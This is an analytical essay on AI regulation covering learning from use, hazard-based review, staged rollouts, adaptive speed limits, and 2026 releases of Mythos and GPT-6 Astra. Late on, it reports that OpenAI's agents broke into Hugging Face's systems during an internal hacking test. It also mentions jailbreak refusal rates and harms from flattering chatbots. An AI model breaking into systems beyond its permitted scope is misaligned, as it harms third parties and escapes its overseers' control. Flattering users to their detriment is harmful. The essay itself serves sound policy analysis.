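If a planner can choose x, the speed of spread is a decision. The earlier example of a product that harms 1 in 10,000 users at first use shows what learning from use implies at different speeds. With a fixed lag of one year, the product harms 10 people if it gains 100,000 users a year and 10,000 people if it gains 100 million.

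Suppose instead that doctors or engineers recognise the harm once they have seen 50 cases. This takes about 500,000 users. The slow product needs five years to reach that number, and the fast one needs about two days. Either way, the product has harmed 50 people by then. If it takes another 30 days to stop the harm, the slow product gains about 8,200 more users and harms about 1 more person, whereas the fast one gains 8.2 million and harms about 820. In general:

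people harmed = cases needed for recognition + harm rate × users gained during the response lag

The slow product now harms about 51 people in total and the fast one about 870. Faster spread still means more deaths if the harm is fatal, but the fast product harms 17 times as many people as the slow one, compared with 1,000 times as many under the fixed lag.

About 94% of the fast product's victims are harmed after somebody has recognised the problem. If the company could switch the product off within a day, about 27 people would be harmed after that point instead of 820. For harms of this kind, a regulator may achieve more by making sure that the company can respond quickly than by demanding a larger trial. Gans discusses a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for governments to license private regulators that can react faster than public agencies.

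The example also casts doubt on a key assumption in Gans's model, that the chance of discovering a harm is proportional to adoption. Under that assumption, a release to 0.05% of the economy would have only a 0.05% chance of revealing the harm. But on a service with a billion users, 0.05% is 500,000 people, enough to produce about 50 cases. If a harm affects users individually and is not extremely rare, a small release will usually reveal it. Learning from use is then a reason to release early to some people, but releasing to everyone has to be justified by the benefits alone.

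In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a newspaper-style commentary, Gans recommends small-scale experiments that could identify harms while it is still possible to limit them. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a trial with limited access. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to decide whether the developer may release the product publicly or must withdraw it.

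Some harms do appear only at scale. Gans mentions that generative AI might demotivate students by making assessment harder, but might also give them new ways to learn. Giving a chatbot to one student in 2,000 would reveal little about how schools would adapt if every student had one. A trial in a whole town would reveal more, but could not show what happens to a national job market. Gans's assumption is more plausible for such effects, but Collingridge's dilemma suggests they are likely to be among the hardest to undo.

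### Harms that use is slow to reveal

The calculation with 50 cases assumed that each case appears immediately. Suppose the harm still occurs at first use but produces no symptoms for a year. The fast product then gains 100 million users before anybody sees the first case, and it harms about 10,900 people before the company stops it, compared with about 61 for the slow product. A one-year delay therefore restores most of the difference that the fixed lag produced.

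People may also not report harms. If they report only 1 case in 100, it takes 5,000 cases to produce 50 reports. The fast product causes that many cases in six months and harms about 5,800 people in total. The slow product would take 500 years, so in practice nobody would ever notice the harm.

Companies that know about an incident may not report it either. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives two examples from 2026. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a repository of code for programmers. It also has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal to the AI Office, which oversees the European Union's rules on AI. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the law is unclear about what companies must report. Still, this is a serious problem for a policy of learning from use, since a company can learn from an incident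 without its competitors or regulators learning anything.

This makes it hard to take comfort from low incident counts. Howell cites Stanford researchers who recorded 123 AI incidents in 2023, which she describes as an infinitesimal proportion of uses. But that figure includes only incidents that somebody noticed, attributed to AI and recorded, so it would be just as low if AI caused a great deal of harm that people blamed on something else.

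A product's harms are especially easy to miss when the same problems are common for other reasons. Suppose 1% of people would have developed some problem anyway, and the product adds 1 case per 10,000 users. Among 500,000 users, there would be about 5,000 ordinary cases, and that number would typically vary by about 70 in either direction by chance, so nobody would notice the 50 cases the product added. More users would help only if researchers could also compare them with similar non-users, and a product that reaches everybody at once leaves few non-users.

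### People who never agreed to be the test

Learning from use also has an ethical problem, because people who use a new product are in an experiment they may not know about. A volunteer in a drug trial hears about the risks beforehand, can leave, and has doctors watching for side effects. Someone whose chatbot switches to a new model overnight has none of these protections.

Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2020), in *Impossible by Conventional Means*, argue that for technologies whose effects depend on how people behave together, testing after deployment deserves as much emphasis as testing before it. Their main example is a 2009 contest in which DARPA, an American military research agency, placed ten red weather balloons at secret locations across the United States. A team from MIT found all ten within nine hours by recruiting helpers through social media, but had to filter out many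 false reports. They see the false reports as an early warning about online misinformation, and call for more public challenges that would expose such problems in AI. The alternative, they point out, is the current practice of internet companies, which run closed focus groups and then release a product worldwide, treating "society as a beta test".

This is a good argument for public trials, but a launch to millions of people differs from a contest, where entrants chose to take part and the organisers published what they found. The case for learning from use also has a weakness, because finding a harm early helps only if somebody then acts on it. The contest exposed the problem in 2009, yet Rutherford and colleagues report that misinformation on social media became more common and more sophisticated over the next ten years.

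Howell suggests that because AI will benefit all of humanity, society should perhaps bear some of the risk of learning about it. This could justify compensating victims with public money, but it does less to answer the problem of consent, since the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit. Companies could solve much of that problem for users by offering early versions only to people who ask for them, but bystanders, such as victims of fraud committed with the product, would still not have consented.

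### Which harms suit early release

Early release works best for faults that appear quickly, that users recognise and report, and that the company can fix for everyone by changing the software. For example, a chatbot might misunderstand a common request or give wrong train times. Review before release would find some of these faults, but ordinary users would find the rest within days and with little harm. AEI, a conservative American think tank, adds that licensing costs burden start-ups more than established companies, which is another reason not to require approval for products whose faults are easy to correct.

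Early release can also be suitable when faults may be more serious, if access is limited. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods, which the company made available to a limited number of employees. During this use, the model failed in ways that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, designed new tests based on the failures, improved its safeguards and then restored limited access. The company takes this as support for iterative deployment. I agree, but the case supports a small, closely monitored release much more than a public launch.

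The case for early release is weaker when the possible harm is catastrophic. If d in Gans's model is 100 instead of 4, a planner who cannot learn should accept at most a 1% chance of harm. Learning from reversible use raises this limit only to about 1.9%. The increase is small because the planner can discover the damage only by suffering it once. "Reversible" in the model means only that people can stop using the technology, and stopping does not undo any deaths it has already caused.

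Thierer would make an exception and allow the strictest precautionary controls if a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life. He gives autonomous weapons as an example. His list does not include speed of spread. It is also probably broader than he intends, because he joins the conditions with "or" and many ordinary harms are tangible or immediate.

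Some people sympathetic to light regulation now think the most capable AI models fall under an exception of this kind. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* after Anthropic declined to make its Mythos model generally available because of the model's hacking abilities. Ball opposes a licensing agency for AI but concludes that laissez-faire is unlikely to work either.

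OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In September 2026, The Tribune's *Balancing capabilities and safeguards crucial for next-gen AI models, says Sam Altman* quoted OpenAI's chief executive as saying that the world needs to understand "how models perform in the real world", but also that the company was slowing its work on later models where safety required it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, the company was holding back a model called GPT‑6.1 Astra and now required models to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release.

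## The case for judging by hazard and use instead of speed

Thierer's list of exceptions does not include speed of spread, and some people would leave it out of the general rule as well. They think a regulator should consider what could go wrong when people use a product for a particular purpose, and give much less weight to how quickly it gains users.

The best-known version for AI comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. They distinguish four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social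 process through which adoption grows, and it may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work. Electric dynamos, for example, hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to rearrange whole buildings before electricity helped them much.

Figures for new users mostly measure availability, since people who get a new model still have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

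This fairly corrects headlines about user numbers, but some harms can occur without diffusion in this sense. Someone who follows dangerous medical advice from a chatbot can get hurt the first time they use it.

### Slow spread where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that diffusion is especially slow where errors have serious consequences. They collected about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason, since testers find it hard to anticipate every situation in which a complex model will be used.

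The American hospital-software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in the test data the prescriptions revealed which patients had it. When nobody on a ward had yet noticed the infection, there was no prescription for the tool to use.

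The case supports judging by use, because the fault appeared only in the setting where people needed the tool to work. But hospitals were already using it, so caution had not prevented its adoption. Where caution does slow AI adoption, regulation is often the reason, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention the FDA's supervision of medical devices. Slow diffusion in medicine is partly a result of review before deployment, so it is a poor argument against such review.

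"AI as Normal Technology" recommends that regulators focus on how people use AI in each sector, and it cites self-driving cars as a success. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had worse safety outcomes, lost its licence and fell behind. Social media turned out worse. Investigators can usually tell whether a car was at fault in a crash, but researchers still disagree about how far recommendation algorithms cause the harms blamed on them. This suggests that regulators should consider whether harms can be traced to a product at least as much as how fast the product is growing.

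Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of controls on the model itself because a model often lacks the context needed to distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. The same request for a persuasive email could serve marketing or phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords. They would put most of the effort against phishing into email filters, safer browsers and staff training. More generally, they favour resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm when it comes. For example, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part. They also list early warning systems and a duty to report incidents.

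In a review for Jotwell, a legal scholar points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is aimed at AI safety laws they consider overly aggressive, and does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Judging by use can be too crude. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against labelling a whole field such as insurance "high-risk", because one insurer may let a model decide claims while another only uses it to read scanned forms.

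### What they have changed since 2025

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that safety regulation might be harder if adoption were too fast for regulators to intervene in time. They had not seen adoption that fast in consequential tasks, but they called the adoption rate "a key metric to track".

Narayanan and Kapoor at first attributed the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast to a cognitive bias, but they later wrote in the AI as Normal Technology guide that this was wrong. People who took up the internet in the 1990s had to wait for cheaper computers and faster connections, and learned as they waited. New AI capabilities reach everyone at once, so people don't get that time to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor still think that this has made diffusion only slightly faster.

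In May 2026 they made a clarification that matters more for review, in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of AI's economic effects but not of its dangers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they wrote that the danger of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Their argument about misuse had never rested on slow diffusion, since an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. A criminal can start using a model the same evening, even though a hospital may need years to start using it safely. This is an important limit on Narayanan's claim, in a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that bottlenecks stand between AI's capabilities and its impacts, "both good and bad".

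Narayanan and Kapoor still oppose any attempt to keep powerful models out of circulation. They estimate that restrictions would delay access to such capabilities by a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are close behind the best ones. But they regard voluntary evaluations before deployment as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare if done well. This is close to endorsing a short review for models with new hacking abilities.

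More recently they have paid more attention to the speed of AI research. In the 2025 guide they wrote that people need not "fret as much" about how fast capabilities develop. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). That November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced regular tests of whether AI can do such research. In it, they also granted that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they object to protecting the status quo for its own sake. I would call this a change of emphasis, since they still want resilience to be central.

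### Slow technologies that did great harm

Leaded petrol and asbestos give reason to doubt that speed is a good proxy for danger. A rule that reserved strict review for fast-spreading products could easily have missed both. Companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines knocking, and even rich countries did not start removing it until the 1970s or later. By then, generations of children had breathed in a metal that damages the developing brain. Asbestos was used in buildings and ships for much of the twentieth century because it resists fire. The cancers it causes usually appear decades after exposure, so for a long time the people handling it had little reason to link their illness to asbestos.

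A rule requiring stricter review of fast-spreading technologies would have covered many harmless ones. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads initially grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, and Threads then turned out to be "something of a dud". Neither did harm on a scale close to that of leaded petrol.

A product that spreads slowly can expose more people than one that spreads fast if its harm takes longer to notice. If a product gains 1 million users a year and its harm goes unrecognised for 40 years, 40 million people will have used it. A product that gains 100 million users a year will have reached about 8 million if people recognise its harm after one month.

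So speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for great harm. It still multiplies the harm from any hazard, as the exposure formula implies. Leaded petrol, for example, would have done even more damage if every driver had switched to it in the first year.

Croy was right that nobody in 1908 could have foreseen the trouble with leaded petrol, but by the 1920s the companies were adding a substance long known to be poisonous. Nobody yet knew whether the small amounts in exhaust would hurt people in the street. A reviewer judging by hazard would have asked this at once, but answering it might have taken years of measurement, and a regulator would have had to decide what to do in the meantime.

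### Sunstein's objection to precaution

The strongest form of the precautionary principle requires regulating a potential risk even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. The burden of proof falls on whoever creates the risk, so a product could be forbidden until its maker proves it safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects this form of the principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) because it "leads in no direction at all". He argues that forbidding an activity also creates risks, so the principle would forbid the ban too.

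Suppose a diagnostic tool would save 1,000 lives a year but has a 1% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 20,000 people before anyone corrected it. Nobody can prove that either releasing or withholding the tool is safe, so a regulator has to compare the expected deaths. The fault would cause 200 deaths on average, whereas a year's delay would lead to 1,000, so release is better. If the fault would kill 1 million people, the average rises to 10,000 deaths, and a year of testing that would reliably find the fault is easily worthwhile.

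The second case shows why the objection does not defeat a narrower principle, which requires extra caution only when a harm could be catastrophic or irreversible. Because this principle does not apply to every risk, it can still guide a choice when only one of the options risks catastrophe. Sunstein himself accepts in *Paralyzing Principle* that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster.

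Even the narrow principle can prevent any decision when both deploying and delaying carry catastrophic risks. A model that can break into power grids may also be the best tool for finding their weaknesses before attackers do. "Irreversible" also needs careful definition, because deaths caused by a delay are irreversible too. The principle needs some threshold of scale, and this is one place where speed should matter, since fast spread may make Collingridge's dilemma worse.

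Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the 1%. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past accidents, but in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nothing comparable exists for AI catastrophes. They prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them proved wrong. Their argument is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts. But a regulator can often tell that a harm would be irreversible without knowing how likely it is, and some precautions, such as a two-week test by outside experts, do little harm if the worry turns out to be unfounded.

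### When one model enters many uses at once

Critics of judging by use can reply that a general-purpose model is released for many uses at once. A medical regulator can examine a sepsis tool, but nobody licenses chatbots as friends, and many people now use them that way. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the AI as Normal Technology guide that AI companions and "AI psychosis", a label for some of the harm that flattering chatbots do to users' mental health, surprised most observers. If a regulator waits to see which uses emerge, millions of people may already have adopted them.

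Many products may also share a fault because they are built on the same model. If 500 products use one model and checking each for the same fault costs $100,000, the checks cost $50 million in total, while testing the model once might cost $1 million. That test would not have caught Epic's mistake, which depended on what doctors had already done for the patient.

I think this reply succeeds for faults that products inherit from the model and for consumer uses that have no regulator. It is much weaker for tasks such as diagnosis, where a regulator can usually require a review of the finished product before hospitals buy it. It succeeds only in part for misuse. Attackers will not wait for a sector's rules, but the phishing example shows that a reviewer often cannot tell a dangerous ability from a useful one. Reviewing the model is most useful for abilities with few harmless uses, such as detailed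 help with making a biological weapon.

### Hazards that nobody knows about

The other main reply is that a regulator cannot judge by hazard if the hazard is unknown, but can easily see a product's growth. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) asks whether AI is normal. According to the May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Thompson concluded that it is not, because its risks are emergent and even its developers do not know them in advance.

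Developers sometimes miss faults. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations because its developers had apparently not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. A longer test conversation could easily have revealed this fault, which was unknown mainly because nobody had looked for it. But if nobody could have foreseen a hazard, an extra year of the same tests probably won't find it. The possibility of such hazards is a better argument for a small first release and close monitoring than for a stricter review.

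Still, speed might be useful for deciding which products to review. Suppose that one of the 100 fastest-growing products has a serious hidden fault, and that a $5 million review would find it. Reviewing all 100 would cost $500 million. Reviewing only the 20 that look most hazardous would save $400 million but might miss the dangerous product. If the fault would do $10 billion of damage, the shorter list is better only if the chance of missing that product is below 4%. A regulator might have met that threshold for leaded petrol, because the poison was an ingredient. For a new general-purpose AI model, the regulator would need to be very confident that it could recognise danger in advance.

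## The case for limiting the pace of rollout

If a regulator decides only once whether a product may go on sale, it has to decide before anyone has used the product in ordinary life. Limiting the pace of rollout replaces that one decision with several. A few people get the product first, and more get it as evidence comes in. The tests before release can then be fairly modest, because any fault they miss affects only the people who have access so far.

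### A rollout in three stages

Imagine that a regulator lets a company offer a new chatbot to 10,000 people, then to 1 million and then to 100 million, on these conditions:

| Users | Minimum time at this stage | Evidence that opens the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | one month | The chatbot has seriously harmed no user, and outside testers have failed to get dangerous instructions out of it |
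| 1 million | six months | The chatbot has still seriously harmed no user, and users have no more mental health crises than similar people who are waiting for access |
| 100 million | none | None, but the company keeps reporting harms |

A company could release a technology to 10,000 users, then 1 million, then 100 million. If none of the first 10,000 is harmed, the regulator can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate of harm is below 3 in 10,000, so the second stage should harm fewer than 300 people. If nobody is harmed in the second stage, the rate is probably below 3 in a million, and the third stage should also harm fewer than 300. If the company went straight from 10,000 users to 100 million, the same early evidence would be compatible with harm to 30,000.

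The first stage can easily miss a fault. If the fault harms 1 in 10,000 users, there is a 37% chance that it harms nobody among the first 10,000. But the second stage would then produce about 100 cases, and the company would have to stop there. An immediate release to all 100 million would harm about 10,000 people.

The minimum times are meant to reveal harms that take a while to appear. A one-month stage is too short to reveal an illness that begins three months after first use, but a six-month stage is long enough. Neither stage would reveal an illness that took ten years to develop.

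In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers around the world without releasing it in stages. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of those computers and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed. This was an easy case for staged release because the fault was immediate and obvious.

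### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, gives a mathematical argument for controlling the spread itself. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about a technology only by waiting, while in Gans's model they learn only from its use. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both, and for combinations of the two, such as a side effect that becomes visible only after many people have used a technology for a long time.

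In the model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. In each period a firm chooses the technology's level, which can stand for how widely people use it or how far the firm has developed it. A higher level brings more benefit if the technology is good and more harm if it is bad, and the firm can never lower the level. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it bears too little of the harm or takes too large a share of the gains, so it tends to raise the level too fast.

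The regulator could respond with taxes, subsidies or bans. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the level in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, given what it has learned by then. It raises the cap after good news and leaves it unchanged after bad news. The firm may stay below the cap.

Gans's numbers can show why a firm might need such a cap. In each period, full release brings society a net gain of 1 if the technology is harmless and a net loss of 3 if it is harmful. The chance of harm is 20%, and nobody can undo a release. Outcomes in the second period are weighted by 0.9. Suppose also, as Gans does not, that a release to just 1% of the economy has a 90% chance of revealing the harm. Immediate release to everyone is worth 0.38 to society. Starting with 1% and then expanding to everyone unless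 the harm appears is worth about 0.66, close to the 0.72 that a perfect test would achieve. But a firm that bears only a quarter of the loss would value immediate release at about 1.24 and gradual release at only 0.71. It would release the technology to everyone immediately unless a regulator capped the first-period release at 1%.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that the adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee of any policy in the model. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly how small a share of the harm the firm bears, so the regulator judges each policy by its worst case. No policy can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by running the technology itself, because the firm might know nothing the regulator doesn't.

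Under the speed limit, a firm that goes up to the cap does what the regulator would have done. A firm that stays below it has either learned something worrying or wants to learn more before expanding. Because the firm cares less about harm than society does, any risk that makes it hold back would also have worried the regulator. In the example, if there were nothing left to learn, the firm would give up on full release only if the chance of harm were above 57%, while society would want it to give up at 25%.

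The second theorem is that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator will want to keep to later. If the regulator added payments to encourage the firm to expand towards the cap, it would later want to cancel them, because they would tempt a firm with private bad news to expand anyway. It would also want to cancel a tax on expansion below the cap, which might stop the firm from expanding when the regulator wanted it to. Keeping to the policy matters because a firm that expects the rules to change may hurry or delay to influence the new ones.

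These results are strong, but the guarantee depends on the regulator's judgement. The worst case covers what the firm might know or want, but not the regulator's mistakes. Both theorems still hold if the regulator is far too fearful and sets the cap far too low.

The model also assumes that the firm wants to expand too quickly. But a company with a cheap diagnostic tool might capture so little of the tool's benefit that it expands too slowly, and a cap cannot speed it up. Finally, the model assumes that nobody can lower the level of deployment. This fits a gene drive, which spreads a genetic change through a wild population, and is why researchers propose testing gene drives in phases. It fits a chatbot less well because the company can switch the chatbot off. If switching it off ends the harm, the cap can rise faster.

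### Making a trial release compulsory

Guerreiro and colleagues explain why a regulator might prefer limiting the number of users to imposing a tax. If a developer had to pay for all the damage it caused, and agreed with the regulator about the risks, it would make the right decisions on its own. But a developer that believes its product is harmless expects never to pay, so the threat does little to restrain it.

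The regulator could instead charge in advance for the damage it expects. But to set the right charge, it would need to know what the developer believes, and developers could lower the charge by pretending to be more worried than they are. A limit on the number of users doesn't require the regulator to know what the developer believes, since an optimistic developer will expand up to the limit.

How large should the trial be? In the model, the chance that a trial of m users produces useful information is (m/κ)^α. Here κ is the number of users that makes this certain, and α is a number below 1. If κ is 1 million and α is 0.5, a trial with 10,000 users has a 10% chance of being informative and one with 250,000 has a 50% chance. The best size is:

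m = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

N is the number of potential users. Λ compares what the information would be worth later, per person, with the expected net loss from letting one more person use the product now. If N is 100 million and Λ is 0.01, the trial should have 250,000 users. If the expected loss per trial user doubled and all else stayed the same, the number would fall to 62,500. If N were 200 million and Λ stayed at 0.01, it would rise to 1 million, because the results would protect more people. So wide reach can be a reason to let more people into the trial.

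The model assumes that a developer can withdraw the product after the trial. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. In that case, the regulator should allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid all others, without any trial. This seems too pessimistic about trials. Even if 250,000 people can never give up a product, a regulator can use what happens to them to decide whether another 100 million should get it, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model.

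The conclusion has also changed since the first version of this work. In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough to reach the best outcome, and they recommended combining testing with liability for harm. The 2026 result depends on assuming that developers are more optimistic than society and that regulators cannot observe what developers believe. Both assumptions are plausible for AI, but liability should still be part of the policy when the regulator knows less than the developer and courts can trace the harm.

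Financial regulators already use limited trials. Since Britain's financial regulator introduced them in 2015, more than 50 regulators have let firms test new products on small numbers of customers under supervision.

### How AI companies have staged their releases

AI companies have staged their releases in very different ways. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes, starting with the smallest in February and ending with the largest in November. Anyone could download each version, and OpenAI could not have taken it back afterward. The stages limited how capable the available model was, rather than how many people could have it.

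In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, got access for defensive work, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided they met Anthropic's security requirements. On 6 October the company launched a larger programme that security teams can apply to join, with three levels of access.

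The Mythos release is only partly an example of the trials in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, though they cite it as one. Anthropic chose organisations that could use Mythos to protect important software, and such users are very unlikely to commit crimes with it. Their experience shows how well Mythos finds flaws, but little about how often the general public would misuse it. Anthropic planned to learn about safeguards separately, by trying them first on a less dangerous model.

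OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through its stages much faster. A limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme were to get it first, on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported that business customers and subscribers paying at least $100 a month began to get it a day later. Subscribers on the $20 plan followed within days, while people on the free plan did not get it, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available*. Stages this short might reveal an obvious technical fault, but any harm that took two weeks to notice would already have reached paying customers.

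OpenAI was more careful with Astra's hacking abilities. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) classed Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of its safety framework, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Fortune (2026) reported that only a small group of testers, including the US government, had full use of these abilities. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access once it was confident that the model would help them while reducing the potential for misuse.

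OpenAI set a slower pace for releasing the model's most dangerous abilities than for the rest of the model. This sensibly combines staging with judging by hazard, because most customers can start using the product while access to its dangerous parts stays limited. It works only if the safeguards hold. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model. There are other safeguards too, but an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once.

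### Time to build defences

A slow rollout also gives people time to prepare. Koh and Sanguanmoo show how to add this to their model by letting a bad technology turn into a good one over time, for example because governments write new laws or engineers invent safeguards. They assume that this change is no easier, and may be harder, once the technology is in wide use. Waiting is then valuable even if nobody learns anything from it.

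The Mythos release is a fairly good test of the idea. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that outsiders could not check the company's data. Anthropic's own update had already addressed the first complaint, explaining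 that most of the usual 90-day period for fixes still lay ahead and that its count probably missed some fixes. The second complaint is harder to answer, because if a company wants credit for the time that a restricted release provides, outsiders need some way to see how well people are using it.

The time is also limited because other developers catch up. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best models anyone could download were about four months behind the best closed ones. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. At a steady rate of 75 fixes every six weeks, maintainers would repair a little over 200 of those 530 flaws in four months. The actual rate may well be higher, but finding flaws faster helps little if nobody has time to fix them. Paying more people to write and check fixes might improve security more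 than another month of restricted access.

Holding a model back may even help attackers once they can download one of similar ability and remove its safeguards, because the restriction then mostly affects defenders who would have followed the rules. The four-month lag is an average across many abilities, and the lag in hacking could be shorter or longer. A cap on access should therefore depend partly on what attackers can already get elsewhere.

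### Slower rollout and slower development

*Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter from July 2026, calls for slower development of the most capable models rather than slower rollout, as does an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published that September. Developers could still train new models under a cap on users, and existing models could still gain users if training stopped.

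A limit on rollout does not prevent harms that begin inside the company. During an internal test of hacking ability in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A cap on customers could not have prevented this, because no customer was involved. OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, and by holding back certain larger runs for longer.

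But slower development limits what people can learn about AI, a drawback that slower rollout mostly avoids. If a company releases a model gradually, people still learn from it, but if the company never trains the model, they can learn only from weaker ones. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 call for a pause in training premature in hindsight, because continued scaling did not cause significant harm and taught people a great deal. Their view is reasonable for 2023, but it leaves open what to do about models that can break into other companies' systems during a test.

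The theorems apply to slowing either deployment or development, since the "level" can stand for either. In practice, experience from use is more informative when a regulator limits deployment. A million uneventful conversations with today's model are good evidence about the next 10 million conversations with it, but weaker evidence about a more capable successor. A regulator who limits development therefore has to rely more on tests and research, and less on experience from use.

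### Who sets the pace and who has to wait

So far the companies have mostly set their own limits. This undermines Koh and Sanguanmoo's argument, which relies on a regulator because the firm bears too little of the harm. A company that promises to expand access once it is "confident" has not said what evidence would make it wait. Even without a regulator, it could publish its conditions for expanding access beforehand, as in the three-stage example, so that outsiders could check whether it kept to them. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the cap and how to enforce it.

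One risk of a public regulator is that large firms would shape the rules to suit themselves. A cap on the number of users would at least restrict mainly the largest companies, because a start-up with 5,000 customers would not reach it. But if each stage of the rollout required an expensive study, the start-up might never get past the first.

Another objection is that small groups miss rare harms, and any single stage does have this limit. A harm that strikes 1 user in a million has only about a 1% chance of appearing among 10,000 users. But each larger stage reveals rarer harms, and people who are still waiting can serve as a comparison group. In the earlier example, a product adds 1 case per 10,000 users to a problem that 1% of people develop anyway. A stage with 10 million users would contain about 1,000 extra cases. Random variation alone would typically produce a difference of about 450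 cases between those users and 10 million similar people without access, so researchers would have a reasonable chance of noticing the harm.

Comparing early users with those still waiting works best if a lottery decides who goes first. Companies usually choose by price or usefulness. Paying customers may differ from other users in age, health or experience, which makes the comparison less reliable, and giving them priority can also seem unfair. After the first stage of the Astra release, Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reported that OpenAI's chief executive apologised to paying subscribers who were still waiting. Such complaints put pressure on companies to shorten the stages.

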